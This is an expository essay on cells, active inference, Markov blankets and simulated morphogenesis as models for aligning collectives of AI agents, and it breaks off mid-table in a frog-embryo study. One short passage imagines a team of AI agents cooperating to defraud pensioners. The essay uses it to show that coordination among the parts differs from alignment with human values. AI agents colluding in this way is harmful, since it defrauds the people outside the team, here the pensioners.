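# Cells, tissues and cancer as models for aligning collectives of AI agents

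## Cells, body plans and the vocabulary of active inference

Trillions of cells, whose distant ancestors lived alone, build a human body and repair it for decades with no cell in charge. Some biologists and theorists of active inference, a mathematical account of how living things perceive and act, describe these cells as agents that pursue their own goals within tissues and organs that pursue larger ones. On this view, cancer occurs when cells stop serving the larger goals. Since 2025, several authors have proposed the body as a model for AI collectives, meaning several AI agents, or the subagents of one system, that work on a joint task. Can the way cells build and maintain a body guide the design of such collectives?

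### From one cell to a body

*The human cell count and size distribution* (Hatton, Galbraith and colleagues, 2023) estimates that a 70-kilogram man has about 36 trillion cells of some 400 types. About 29 trillion of them are red blood cells and platelets, which have no nucleus. According to *The origin of animals*, all animals descend from a single-celled organism that lived more than 600 million years ago. Some of the nearest relatives of animals form groups when separate cells come together, but animal multicellularity is purely clonal, according to *Clonal-aggregative multicellularity tuned by salinity in a choanoflagellate*. All the cells in an animal's body descend from the one cell it began as, so they carry nearly the same genes.

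The fertilised egg divides repeatedly, and the resulting cells differentiate, switching on different genes to become muscle, nerve or skin. In morphogenesis, the production of form, cells migrate, change shape, divide and die until an organ or a whole body has its proper layout. Some animals can repeat part of this process as adults, which biologists call regeneration. An axolotl, a kind of salamander, regrows a whole limb wherever the cut falls, and the growth stops when the limb is complete. This example is important in the developmental biologist Michael Levin's *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”* (2019). Friston, Levin and colleagues (2015) wrote in *Knowing one's place* that it was largely unknown how cells coordinate to reach a correct large-scale shape and how they stop once they have it.

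Whatever the answer, it involves signals between cells. Many of these signals are chemical, but others are electrical, and not only in nerves. Pumps and channels in a cell's membrane maintain different concentrations of ions inside and outside the cell, which produces a voltage across the membrane. Nearly all human cells hold a steady voltage of between −10 and −90 millivolts, depending on their type, according to *Electrospinning for Mimicking Bioelectric Microenvironment in Tissue Regeneration*.

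Neighbouring cells can influence one another's voltage through gap junctions, which are protein channels that let ions and small molecules pass directly from one cell's interior to the other's. Each cell contributes half of the channel, usually a ring of six connexin proteins. *The Concise Guide to PHARMACOLOGY 2023/24* gives the size limit as 1,000 daltons, so nutrients and many signalling molecules can pass through but nearly all proteins cannot.

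Rühl, Hussein and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-millivolt voltage imaging reveals gap junction-mediated bioelectric contact inhibition*, measured one effect of this coupling. They gave cultured human kidney cells a fluorescent protein whose brightness tracks voltage changes of less than a millivolt. The voltage of isolated cells fluctuated spontaneously, and fluctuated more when the cells carried extra copies of either of two ion channels common in tumours. In connected clusters the fluctuations shrank, with a variance inversely proportional to the number of cells. They returned when the researchers disrupted the gap junctions. Coupled cells damp one another's fluctuations passively, so no cell needs to aim for a steady voltage, but the group gains an electrical stability that its members lack on their own.

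The US National Cancer Institute defines cancer as a disease in which cells multiply without control and invade other regions of the body, a definition quoted in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *What is Cancer Anyway?* (2024). In *Updating the Definition of Cancer* (2023), the urologist Kenneth Pienta and colleagues add that these transformed cells evolve by natural selection as heritable changes accumulate among them.

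### Set points

This literature takes the notion of a goal that it applies to cells from control engineering, and the standard example is a thermostat. A thermostat set to 20 degrees compares the room's temperature with that figure, then turns the heating on if the room is colder and off if it is warm enough. If someone opens a window, the heating runs longer and the temperature comes back to 20 degrees. That temperature is the set point, the value or pattern that a regulating system restores after a disturbance.

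Levin uses "goal" in this sense, without implying desire or awareness. *From Cancer to AI Alignment* (Lyons, Pio-Lopez and Levin, 2026) therefore counts a thermostat as an agent, in a minimal sense that also includes a bacterium and a person cleaning a house. If cells are agents in this sense, they regulate something, but we still have to find out what they regulate and how flexibly.

A set point can also be a pattern. Levin treats the target morphology, the anatomical form on which growth and repair converge, as the set point of a group of cells. An amputation is then the disturbance, the missing part of the limb is the error, and growth continues until the error is gone. The length of a limb is not a property of any one cell, so if something in the animal compares the present limb with the proper one, the comparison must take place in the group.

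### Active inference

A thermostat stores one number, its target temperature. Active inference replaces that number with a probability distribution and treats regulation as a kind of statistical inference. In this framework, an agent has a generative model, which is a probabilistic model of what causes its sensations, including the states it expects or prefers to be in. The agent updates its beliefs and also acts to make its sensations match the model's predictions.

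*Free energy* (Mann, Pain and Kirchhoff, 2022) explains the mathematics using the example of a cat that is always in one of two rooms and always making one of two noises. Its owner has tallied how often the cat makes each noise in each room, and this tally is the owner's generative model.

| | Meow | Purr |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 40% | 20% |
| Bedroom | 10% | 30% |

The owner, sitting in the living room, hears a meow. The noise is the sensation, *s*, and the room the cat is in is its hidden cause, *x*. The model gives a 40% probability to a meow from the kitchen and 10% to a meow from elsewhere, so the total probability of a meow is 50%. The surprise of a sensation is the negative logarithm of its probability under the model, −ln p(s), so less probable sensations are more surprising. The meow's surprise is −ln 0.5, or about 0.693. By Bayes' rule, the owner should be 80% confident that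 the cat is in the kitchen, since 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

That calculation is easy because there are only two rooms. To find the probability of a sensation, one must add up every hidden cause that could have produced it, and the sum soon becomes impossible. de Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, gives the case of a small model with 80 unknown parameters of ten possible values each, for which the sum has 10<sup>80</sup> terms. Statisticians therefore work with a substitute, the variational free energy:

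F = KL[q(x) || p(x|s)] − ln p(s)

Here q(x) is the agent's current belief about the hidden cause, and p(x|s) is the belief that Bayes' rule gives after the sensation. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution departs from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. Free energy equals the divergence between what the agent believes and what it ought to believe, plus the surprise of what it has sensed. Because the divergence is never negative, free energy is an upper bound on how surprising sensations are under a generative model. An agent can compute free energy without knowing either term on the right, because the two combine into an average, over the agent's own beliefs, of ln[q(x)/p(x,s)], which uses only those beliefs and the entries of the table. This free energy is a quantity of information, distinct from the free energy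 of thermodynamics.

If the owner ignores the meow and keeps the 60% that the table gives the kitchen overall, the divergence is 0.105 and the free energy is 0.798. If the owner becomes certain of the kitchen, the divergence is 0.223 and the free energy is 0.916. At 80%, the divergence is zero and the free energy falls to 0.693, which equals the surprise.

The surprise stayed at 0.693 throughout. Changing a belief closes the gap between free energy and surprise but does not change the surprise of a sensation already received. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) corrects a common statement in the literature by pointing out that minimising free energy minimises an upper bound on surprise, which does not guarantee that surprise itself is at its minimum. To get less surprising sensations, an agent has to act, which is the "active" part of active inference.

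In a second toy example from Mann and colleagues, an agent dies if its surface temperature reaches four units above or below zero. The temperature moves by one unit at each step, and it moves in the direction the agent chooses 95% of the time. The agent's model assigns a probability of 40% to a temperature of zero, 5% each to plus and minus three, and no probability to the fatal temperatures. Surprise is about 0.9 at zero, 3.0 at plus or minus three, and infinite at plus or minus four. In the simulation, an agent that warmed itself when cold and cooled itself when hot stayed mostly within one unit of zero. An agent that acted at random reached a fatal temperature after 80 steps.

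The first agent is in effect a thermostat whose set point is a distribution of temperatures. This distribution describes both the temperatures the agent expects and the temperatures that are good for it. Mann and colleagues say this double reading is unorthodox and needs justification, since a person can expect illness without preferring it. Defenders reply that a tally of the states in which an organism's ancestors survived is both a forecast and a standard of health. When an agent plans ahead, theorists use a related quantity, expected free energy, which averages over future sensations.

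All this assumes a boundary between the agent and its surroundings. Active inference defines that boundary as a Markov blanket, the sensory and active states that statistically separate a system's inside from its outside. Friston and colleagues use the surface of a cell as their example. The outside affects the interior through sensory states, such as those of the membrane, and the interior affects the outside through active states, such as those of the protein filaments that move the cell. Once the complete state of the blanket is known, the interior provides no further information about the outside. For any one cell, the other cells of the body are part of the outside, and it can detect them only through the signals that reach it. Gap junctions make the boundary less clear because they connect the interiors of cells directly. Theorists also draw blankets around groups of cells that each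 have their own.

Researchers disagree about how much this vocabulary commits its users to. de Vries makes the modest claim that, under suitable assumptions, an observer can describe systems that keep their structure as if they minimised free energy. Ramstead (2024), in *The Free Energy Principle*, extends the description to rocks and grants that the principle can no more be falsified than calculus can; only the specific generative models that researchers build with it can be tested. Mann and colleagues compare the principle to the remark that a ball bearing rolls as though it were trying to minimise its gravitational energy, which is true but does not put the ball in the same class as an animal that seeks low ground to escape predators. Describing a cell as having beliefs is therefore useful when a specific model built on that description predicts the cell's behaviour better than a description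 without beliefs.

### Two relations called alignment

In part-whole alignment, the parts of a system act for the goals of the whole, whatever those goals are. Cells are said to be aligned with a body in this sense. AI researchers usually use "alignment" to mean something different. *The cognitive science of AI alignment* (2026) defines aligning AI systems as ensuring that they act consistently with human values even when nobody is monitoring them.

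A system can have part-whole alignment without being aligned with human values, and the reverse. A murderer's liver cells serve the body as well as anyone else's do. A team of AI agents that cooperates flawlessly to defraud pensioners has excellent part-whole alignment but harms people outside the team. If one agent refuses and alerts the police, part-whole alignment fails, as most people would want it to. A designer who copied the body's methods perfectly would still have to decide which goals the collective serves and whether they are good for anyone else. Lyons and colleagues start from the usual definition of alignment, a fit between AI behaviour and human intentions and values, and then apply to it a theory of how cells come to serve a body. Using that theory to explain alignment with human values needs a separate justification.

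### Where the idea came from

The oldest ingredient is cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. In 1943 Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow argued that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, in which signals from the goal correct the course of the action. Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* recounts that their paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's unsuccessful wartime attempt to build a device that would predict the path of enemy aircraft. Four years after the paper, the British cybernetician Ross Ashby built the Homeostat, an early machine whose set point belonged to a group. Asaro's *An historical essay on cybernetics* describes how its four interconnected electrical units searched for a pattern of currents that would let the whole ensemble resist disturbances.

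The neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed the free-energy principle in the mid-2000s as a theory of the brain. According to Ramstead, researchers generalised it during the 2010s and have since applied it to immune systems, social networks and robots. In 2015 Friston and colleagues applied it to body plans, simulating eight identical cells that sort themselves into a simple body with a head and a tail. They explicitly linked the work to the cybernetic theorem that every good regulator is a model of its environment. Levin, a co-author, had come to the subject from experiments on development and regeneration. In 2019 he introduced the term "cognitive light cone" for the size, in space and time, of the largest goal a system can pursue. He described cancer as a shrinking of this cone from the scale of a body to that of a cell.

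The extension to machines is recent. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) treats defection as a risk of any system built from competent parts. It says "robot cancer" is not yet an issue because engineers mostly give a machine's parts very little autonomy. That reason does not apply to AI collectives whose members choose their own actions.

The argument from bodies to AI has three steps. First, cells are agents with small goals, and the signals between them bind them into a larger agent whose goal is to maintain the body. Second, cancer arises when cells lose that connection and revert to goals at the scale of a single cell. Third, an AI collective also consists of agents that could pursue narrower goals at the expense of the whole, so its designers should use the kinds of mechanisms that keep a body together.

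## When a group of agents counts as one agent

If signals bind cells into a larger agent, the body is a nested agent, meaning an agent whose parts are themselves agents. But groups can exchange signals without forming an agent, as people in a bus queue do, so we need a test for when a group counts as one. Active inference theorists look for a Markov blanket around the group, while Levin looks for a goal that the group pursues.

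### Blankets around blankets

de Vries sets out when an observer can describe several active inference agents as one larger agent. Consider two neighbouring cells in a tissue, whose receptors provide their sensory states and whose secretion of signalling molecules provides their active states. de Vries divides the sensory, active and external states by the direction they face. Inward-facing states connect a cell to other members of the group, and outward-facing states connect it to the world beyond. When one cell signals to the other, the influence runs along a chain:

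interior of cell 1 → secretion by cell 1 → molecules in the fluid between the cells → receptors of cell 2 → interior of cell 2

If we now draw a boundary around both cells, some of these states change their place:

| State of a single cell | Example | Place in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | Gene activity | Internal |
| Inward-facing sensory and active | Receptors and secretion facing other cells | Internal |
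| Inward-facing external | Fluid between the cells | Internal |
| Outward-facing sensory and active | Receptors and secretion at the tissue's surface | Blanket |
| Outward-facing external | The rest of the body | External |

The fluid lay outside both cells but lies inside the tissue, so a group can contain things that belong to none of its members.

The group qualifies as an agent if it meets three conditions. Its members must influence one another only through their blankets, as in the chain above, and never through a direct link between their interiors. Events within each member must run faster than the exchanges between members, so that fast fluctuations average out and a few slowly changing variables suffice to describe the group. Lastly, the group needs a steady state, in which the probability of finding it in any given condition stays constant even though the system is not at thermodynamic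 equilibrium. When all three conditions hold, the group follows the same equation as a single agent:

rate of change of (s, u) ∝ ∇ log p(y, u, s)

Here s, u and y are the group's internal, active and sensory states, and p is their steady-state probability. ∇ gives the direction, among changes to s and u, in which log p rises most steeply. The group therefore tends to move from improbable states towards probable ones, which are less surprising. A disturbed tissue, for example, would drift back to its usual condition. De Vries grants that reading the group's internal states as beliefs about the outside world is optional, but this interpretation appeals to engineers because they could then build a team of agents with the same methods as a single agent.

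### A simulation of groups within groups

Palacios, Razi and colleagues (2020), in *On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation*, set out to give the first numerical demonstration that Markov blankets can form around other Markov blankets. They simulated sixteen cells that could move on a plane and secrete three chemical signals, which weakened exponentially with distance. Each cell could become one of three types, named after the parts of a blanketed system: internal, active or sensory. Each cell inferred its type from the signals it sensed, then moved and secreted so that its sensations matched those expected for that type.

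The sixteen cells settled into a structure that resembled a single cell, with one internal cell at the centre, a ring of active cells around it, and an outer layer of sensory cells. Palacios and colleagues had not specified how many cells of each type there should be or where they should go.

Palacios and colleagues had, however, specified which types of cell should receive signals from which. An internal cell expected signals from internal and active cells, a sensory cell expected them from sensory and active cells, and an active cell expected them from all three types. Internal and sensory cells thus expected no direct contact with each other, and this separation defines a blanket. Every cell started out assuming that it belonged to a group with a blanket, and only had to find its role. The researchers assume that natural selection would supply such expectations in a real organism. The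 sixteen cells had no environment other than one another, so the simulation did not test whether the outer layer would shield the centre from an outside world.

A larger simulation had 256 cells in sixteen groups of sixteen. To save computing time, Palacios and colleagues modelled the individual cells of only one group and assumed that the other fifteen groups behaved like it on average. Each cell now had expectations about its own role in its group and its group's role among the others. Cells settled their own roles quickly but took longer to agree on their group's role, and one cell remained uncertain until the final step. This difference in speed is the separation of timescales that de Vries requires.

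In the first simulation, randomly changing the cells' starting positions did not alter their final arrangement. Changing the cells' expectations, or how fast signals faded, could alter it and produce more than one internal cell. Palacios and colleagues report that the structure may fail to form if the cells start too far from their final arrangement, and that the simulations cover only the last stage of self-organisation. They show that cells can build a blanket if they start near that arrangement and already expect to be part of one, but do not claim that every group of free-energy-minimising agents will organise itself in this way.

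A group can also hold information that its members lack individually. In *Neural and phenotypic representation under the free-energy principle*, Ramstead, Hesp and colleagues (2020) simulated ensembles of neurons that shared one generative model, and recovered information about a stimulus from the ensemble's activity. They suggest that the same account applies to any group of living systems with a shared model.

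### The cognitive light cone

Levin defines the boundary of an agent by the size of its goals. He uses the term "cognitive light cone" for the events, however distant in space and time, that a system can measure and tries to regulate. The term excludes events that the system only influences. The name comes from physics, where an event's light cone contains everything that could affect the event or be affected by it.

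Levin illustrates the idea by drawing each agent's cone on a diagram of space against time. A tick's cone is tiny because the tick has little memory and senses and acts on only what is right beside it. A dog remembers a good deal but cannot concern itself with what will happen next month or in the next town. A human can remember most of a century, plan decades ahead and try to change events on the other side of the planet. The cones differ in shape as well as size, so they do not form a single ranking from simple to complex.

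We can identify the members of a group agent by looking for the parts that together compare the present state with a goal and act on the difference. No single part has to do all of this. Agents can also be nested, since a swarm, the animals in it, their organs and their cells may each have their own goals. Levin proposes to discover these agents by experiment, level by level, but he calls the diagram only semi-quantitative and says the scheme needs much more work before biologists or AI researchers can apply it directly. There is also dispute over whether the word "goal" should be applied to cells at all.

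### Five test cases

The pebble is the standard problem case for the blanket definition. Van Es and Kirchhoff (2021), in *Between pebbles and organisms*, show how to give it a blanket, with its surface molecules as the sensory states, the layer beneath them as the active states, and the rest of the stone as the internal states. The pebble acts on its surroundings by releasing heat. A shingle beach then becomes a blanket of blankets. One objection is that a pebble needs no exchange with its environment to remain a pebble, so it lacks the kind of steady state that the theory requires. But van Es and Kirchhoff point out that some other lifeless systems do have one. Levin's definition excludes the pebble, because a chipped pebble does nothing to restore its shape and so has no goal and no light cone.

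Whether a crowd on a railway platform counts as one agent depends on how long we watch it. Passengers affect one another through what they see, hear and feel, so they meet the coupling condition. The crowd disperses when the train comes, so it has no steady state over an hour, though averaging over months might reveal one. Under Levin's definition, the crowd is more clearly not an agent, because there is nothing it tries to restore as a whole, even if each passenger is planning years ahead. A group of agents with large light cones may therefore have a small one or none.

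An ant colony fits both definitions well. Ants influence each other through scent trails on the ground, just as cells signal through the fluid between them. A single ant reacts in seconds, while the colony changes over weeks. Levin cites research on termite colonies, which repair large damage to nests far bigger than any termite. The colony's blanket is hard to draw because foragers wander and an ant may work inside the nest one day and outside it the next. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) addresses such cases with blankets that can move, change their membership and perhaps consist of separate pieces.

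The two definitions treat the gap junctions in a tissue differently. Levin counts these junctions as part of what binds cells into a larger self, and reports that regions of an embryo can act as a unit. If researchers disturb the signals that distinguish an embryo's left side from its right, a region may take on the wrong identity at random, but all its cells take on the same one. That uniformity is evidence of strong coupling, though it doesn't show that the region has a goal. However, gap junctions link the interiors of cells directly, which de Vries's condition on coupling forbids. A modeller can count the channels as part of each cell's blanket, but the more freely molecules pass through them, the less the blanket separates the cells. The tissue could still have a blanket of its own, though the claim that each cell inside it remains a separate agent becomes weaker. Levin accepts a version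 of this point, since he holds that an inner agent keeps its own self only to the extent that it restricts the flow of information from its neighbours.

A team of AI agents might communicate by reading and writing one shared memory. This memory is outside each agent but inside the team, like the fluid between cells. If outsiders can write to it directly, however, it is a sensory state in the team's blanket. The timescales fit only if the agents reason much faster than the memory changes. A team that its users assemble for one task and then dissolve has no steady state, but a team that keeps a website running for years may come close to one. The website team would also have a light cone, because it restores the site after each failure, and the memory would let it pursue goals that outlast any one agent's session. Without a shared goal, a team with a shared memory would have a boundary but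 little or no light cone.

The two definitions therefore select different groups. The blanket definition is based on how influence flows, so it can include things that regulate nothing. Levin's definition is based on what a system regulates and does little to specify how separate its parts must remain. The colony and the website team can satisfy both because their members coordinate through something shared while keeping their own internal states.

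### Boundaries in the model or in the world

In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) object that theorists have turned a statistical tool into a physical object. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in 1988 to simplify reasoning about networks of variables. Suppose a burglar alarm responds to movement, which either a burglar or a cat can cause. Once you know that something moved, learning that it was the cat does not change your estimate of whether the alarm went off. The movement is the alarm's Markov blanket, but it is not a physical boundary around the alarm. Bruineberg and colleagues call blankets like this "Pearl blankets", and those that supposedly mark the real edge of an organism "Friston blankets". They argue that the success of Pearl blankets does not justify Friston blankets.

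Their main example is the knee-jerk reflex. Neurons in the spine make the leg kick, and they may fire because a doctor has tapped the knee with a hammer or because the patient's brain has sent a command. If you know that the neurons fired, learning that there was no hammer makes a command from the brain more likely, so the hammer carries information about the command. By Pearl's rule, the blanket around the command must then include the hammer, even though the hammer is not part of the patient.

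Adding detail to the model changes where the blanket falls. The hammer really strikes a tendon, which stretches a muscle, which excites a sensory nerve, and there is always a cause closer to the neuron to add. Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that a blanket's location depends partly on the modeller's choices about variables, data and level of detail. If they are right, finding a tissue's blanket cannot settle whether the tissue is an agent, because another reasonable model of the same tissue may have its blanket elsewhere.

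In *The empire strikes back*, Ramstead (2021) replies that the two blankets are one mathematical object in two settings. Similarly, 1 is the same number among the whole numbers, where its nearest neighbours are 0 and 2, and among the real numbers, where it has infinitely many closer neighbours. He also defends an instrumentalist reading, which treats scientific models as useful fictions. On this reading, a blanket is part of a model of an organism's boundary, and researchers can compare that model with rivals by how well each accounts for the data. In *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) see a continuum between the blanket as a modelling tool and the blanket as a real boundary. Modellers can move towards the real boundary by adding features that matter to it, such as the way a cell produces its own membrane.

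Given these replies, biologists can still use Markov blankets, but they have to give up the stronger claim that the mathematics alone can show that a tissue is one agent or that a cell has beliefs. Either conclusion needs evidence about the particular tissue or cell.

### How many systems the mathematics covers

A more technical objection concerns the step from having a blanket to behaving like an agent. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, found two definitions of a blanket in the literature. Under the first, the outside acts on the interior only through the blanket. Under the second, the interior and the outside are statistically independent given the blanket. For each definition, they constructed a system that meets it but not the other.

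Two things that don't influence each other directly can still be statistically dependent, even when the state of whatever connects them is known. Imagine two people in separate rooms who communicate only by notes passed through a slot, and who both remember yesterday's notes. Reading the note now in the slot does not make their thoughts independent, because each still carries traces of earlier messages. In de Vries's account of groups, the condition on coupling is supposed to ensure that the outward-facing states screen the group from its surroundings. This infers a lack of shared information from a lack of direct influence, and Biehl and colleagues' counterexample shows that the inference can fail without further assumptions.

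They also gave a counterexample to the original proof that a system with a blanket will appear to perform Bayesian inference. Later versions of the theory add assumptions to avoid such problems. When Biehl and colleagues combined one of these assumptions with the first definition, the sensory states could no longer influence the interior directly, which makes "sensory" a doubtful name for them. The critique does not apply to agents that researchers design from the start to minimise free energy, including Palacios and colleagues' simulated cells. But the claim that a group of such agents automatically becomes a larger agent relies on deriving agency from a blanket, which is the kind of derivation Biehl and colleagues dispute.

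In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) examined how often the assumptions hold in the simplest suitable systems, whose parts interact weakly and linearly and are subject to random noise. The required blanket and the required limits on the circulating flows that help to keep a system away from equilibrium appeared together only in a very narrow range of cases. Those cases needed a symmetry between perception and action that would be highly unusual in a living thing. Aguilera and colleagues expect the assumptions to hold even less often when interactions are stronger and nonlinear.

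Aguilera and colleagues also found that the theory describes how a system changes on average given the present state of its blanket, but what a particular organism does next also depends on its history. They compare this to saying that a population maximises its fitness on average, from which we can predict little about what any one animal will do.

Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, accept that Aguilera and colleagues found a real ambiguity in earlier papers, but argue that Aguilera's group misinterpreted the relation between surprise and free energy. On the charge of narrowness, *One person's modus ponens* (2022) cites a proof that the probability of finding a blanket between parts of a system approaches 1 as the system gains dimensions. Cells and tissues have a vast number of dimensions, so small linear systems may be a poor guide to them.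 But the proof uses a weaker "soft" blanket, which does not entirely seal the inside from the outside.

The answer also makes it harder to use blankets to pick out agents. If only a narrow class of systems has blankets, bodies may not belong to it. If nearly every large system has one, then so do beaches and crowds, and finding one around a tissue is very little evidence that the tissue is an agent. *A Matter of Time* (2026) accepts that having a blanket does not make a system alive or an agent. It treats blankets as a way to redescribe systems that qualify on other grounds, namely their organisation and capacity for measurement and control.

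van Es and Kirchhoff propose one such ground, which they call autonomy. A system is autonomous if its processes sustain one another in a loop and would run down without that support. In a cell, metabolism builds the membrane, the membrane makes it possible to regulate what enters and leaves, and this regulation feeds metabolism. The water and stones that shape a pebble form no such loop. When van Es and Kirchhoff tried to express autonomy in the language of blankets, they succeeded only in part. Support can run one way, for example, whereas the coupling between blanketed systems runs both ways. Autonomy is therefore an additional requirement, and a demanding one for AI. The website team might have a blanket and a sizeable light cone, but so long as people supply its electricity and maintain its servers, it does not sustain itself as a cell does.

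## How cells could infer their place in a body plan

Palacios and colleagues' simulated cells only had to arrange themselves into some structure with a blanket. An embryo has to produce one particular body, with a head at one end and a tail at the other. Friston and colleagues had simulated this harder task in 2015 and found that it is circular, because a cell can infer its place only from signals that other cells send once they have inferred theirs. For example, a cell might recognise the head region by a chemical that head cells release, but at the start there are no head cells to release it.

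Friston and colleagues propose that every cell has the same generative model of the finished body and uses it to work out which part of that body it is. The cells are like actors who have all received the whole script but no cast list. Each actor has to work out which part to play from the lines the others speak, and at first nobody knows which lines to speak. They can still make progress because they all have the same script, so when one actor hesitantly speaks a first line, the others can infer which part is probably taken.

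### Eight cells with one model

The target is a simple body with eight places and four cell types. Each cell's model is in effect a table with one row per place. Each row gives the place's location, the mix of four chemical signals a cell there should release, and the concentrations it should detect once all eight cells are in position. Every cell releases the first signal, which mainly controls spacing. The other three are on or off, and their combinations distinguish the cell types.

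Signals weaken with distance, so the concentrations that reach cell *i* are

λᵢ = τ Σⱼ cⱼ exp(−k dᵢⱼ)

Here cⱼ is the mix of signals that cell *j* releases, dᵢⱼ is the distance between cells *i* and *j*, and k sets how quickly the signals fade. The factor τ grows with time, as if the cells were gradually adding receptors to their surfaces.

A cell does not know which row of the table applies to it. It keeps a score ψ for each of the eight places, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that add up to one:

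σₖ = exp(ψₖ) / Σₘ exp(ψₘ)

The cell predicts what it should sense by averaging the rows, weighted by these probabilities. Its prediction error is the difference between what it senses and what it predicted. The cell reduces this error by changing its scores (perception) and by moving or by releasing signals (action).

A simplified example shows how the loop works. Suppose a cell has only two options, head and tail, and is 60% confident that it is head. It then detects a signal that is three times likelier at the head than at the tail. By Bayes' rule, its confidence in "head" becomes

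(0.6 × 3) / (0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1) = 1.8 / 2.2 ≈ 0.82

In the softmax function, the signal has added ln 3, or about 1.1, to the score for "head". The simulated cells adjust their scores gradually instead of applying Bayes' rule in one step, but such a signal would move the scores in the same direction.

The new belief changes where the cell moves and how strongly it signals. If the head belongs 10 units along the body and the tail at 0, the cell was moving toward 6 and now moves toward 8.2. If only head cells release a certain signal, the cell raises its output of that signal from 60% to 82% of full strength. This gives its neighbours clearer evidence of where the head is, which helps them settle on other places. Their signals in turn give the first cell better evidence of its own place.

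Two cells that settle in the same place both detect too much of the local signal and too little from the place left empty, so their predictions keep failing. The free energy of the whole group is lowest when each cell has its own place and has identified it correctly. The cells are interchangeable, so there are 40,320 equally good ways to assign eight of them to eight places. Small random differences in their initial scores lead the group towards one of these. However, the cells may not reach it, because each one only follows the local slope of free energy and could get stuck in a poorer arrangement. Running the simulation is the way to find out whether they reach it.

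### Normal, divided and malformed bodies

Friston and colleagues ran the simulation for 32 steps, each representing several minutes. The cells all started at the same point. Free energy rose briefly because they dispersed too fast, then fell sharply as they moved towards their places. At about the eighth step, they began to take on distinct types. The researchers stopped the run early to show the cells' remaining uncertainty. Some cells still confused head with body or body with tail, but none confused head with tail. The researchers report that this confusion cleared up when the run continued.

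In another run, they cut the embryo in two after eight steps and duplicated the cells in each half. Cells that had been developing into a tail lost some of their specialisation, then formed a complete body with a head. The other half also formed a complete body but took slightly longer.

The model does not include cell division, so the researchers supplied the extra cells. The cells stop moving and changing type when they have no prediction error left to correct, which could explain how a body stops remodelling itself. The model does not explain how a body stops growing, because the number of cells never depends on what they infer.

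The researchers also changed how strongly cells responded to signals, including a chemical gradient from outside the group. They left the model of the body unchanged.

| Change in sensitivity | Resulting body |
|---|---|
| Lower, to the outside gradient | Cells stay unsure of their type |
| Higher, to the vertical part of that gradient | Body is compressed vertically |
| Doubled, to signals inside the cell | Cells fail to migrate or specialise, and the body shrinks |
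| Lower, to the signal that head cells release | Head is too small |
| Lower, to the third signal | Body cells fail to specialise |

The compressed body forms because cells that overestimate the gradient get the reading they expect before they have travelled far enough. In this account, faulty readings can produce a malformed body even when every cell has the right plan.

### Criticism of the wider theory

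Friston and Levin developed the approach further with Franz Kuchling and Georgi Georgiev in *Morphogenesis as Bayesian inference* (2020). Their simulations produced bodies with two heads or two tails, as can happen in regenerating flatworms, according to *Active inference, morphogenesis, and computational psychiatry* (Pio-Lopez, Kuchling and colleagues, 2022). The four researchers also simulated the first steps of cancer by giving one cell false beliefs about what it should sense and do. They could cause or correct errors of form by changing how cells made inferences, without changing the generative model that represents the cells' DNA. Because the researchers imposed the false beliefs, the cancer simulation shows what such beliefs would lead to but not why a cell would acquire them.

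Kuchling and colleagues also tried to derive the approach from the principle of least action in physics. According to this principle, a thrown ball takes the path for which a quantity called the action is stationary, usually at a minimum. *Forced Friends*, a critique of attempts to link this principle with the free-energy principle, disputes several steps in the derivation. The 2020 paper accounts for lost energy by treating friction as proportional to speed, which is at best an approximation for living cells. It applies the principle to the average behaviour of a group of cells but has no theory of which cells may be grouped together, so a modeller could keep redrawing the group until it fitted the principle. The derivation also assumes that the system would eventually visit every possible state, which nobody has proved for systems that lose energy.

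These objections concern the claim that development must follow from physics in this way. The eight cells sort themselves in the simulation whether or not the derivation succeeds. But the simulation shows only that this kind of inference could build a body, and biologists need evidence from embryos to find out whether embryos use it.

In *The art of abstraction*, a published comment on the paper, the physicist Arto Annila (2020) questions whether cells infer anything. Annila argues that the model only correlates inputs with outputs, while real development consists of causes and effects. A developing system "does not know where it is on its way", Annila writes. A cell moves along a chemical gradient until the gradient disappears, which results in a steady state. Annila grants that the model captures an important part of this process, because its cells change the gradients that guide them.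 But if a description without beliefs predicts the same movements, there is no need to attribute beliefs to the cells.

Another comment, *“Constraining” the probability toward a specified attractor*, mentions a finding that the embryologist Gerhard Fankhauser described in 1945. Newts with extra sets of chromosomes have cells twice the normal size, but their organs and ducts are the normal size because they contain half as many cells. This is a problem for a model that assigns each cell one of eight places, since four larger cells would leave half the places empty. The model could represent such a newt if each place stood for a region of tissue, but it would then need a way for cells to adjust how many of them fill a region.

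### A test on frog embryos

Friston and colleagues proposed in 2015 that researchers fit such models to measurements of real development, using statistical methods that neuroscientists already apply to brain activity, and then compare rival models by how well each accounted for the data. Pio-Lopez and colleagues instead tested one prediction of the theory on frog embryos. They built on the idea in the title of Giovanni Pezzulo's *Disorders of morphogenesis as disorders of inference* (2020). Pezzulo co-authored both the original simulation and the frog study.

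The prediction concerns precision, the weight a cell gives to a source of information. Formally, precision is the inverse of a signal's expected variance, so a cell that assigns high precision to a signal expects little noise in it. When Pio-Lopez and colleagues made all eight simulated cells assign far too much precision to their chemical senses, every cell became intestine and the group failed to form a body. With too little precision, several cells never specialised. When only two cells had excessive precision, one head cell ended up beside the intestine. The researchers corrected this error by reducing both the two cells' signalling and their sensitivity to other cells' signals.

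Some neuroscientists believe that dopamine controls precision in the brain. Pio-Lopez and colleagues therefore predicted that thioridazine, a drug that blocks dopamine receptors, would disrupt the development of frog embryos. They treated six batches of 100 embryos and compared them with the same number of untreated embryos.

| Defect | Treated embryos (of 600) | Untreated embryos (of 600) | Treated cases in the worst batch |
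|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal face | 81 | 0 | 55 |
| Swelling (oedema) | 76 | 9 | 46 |
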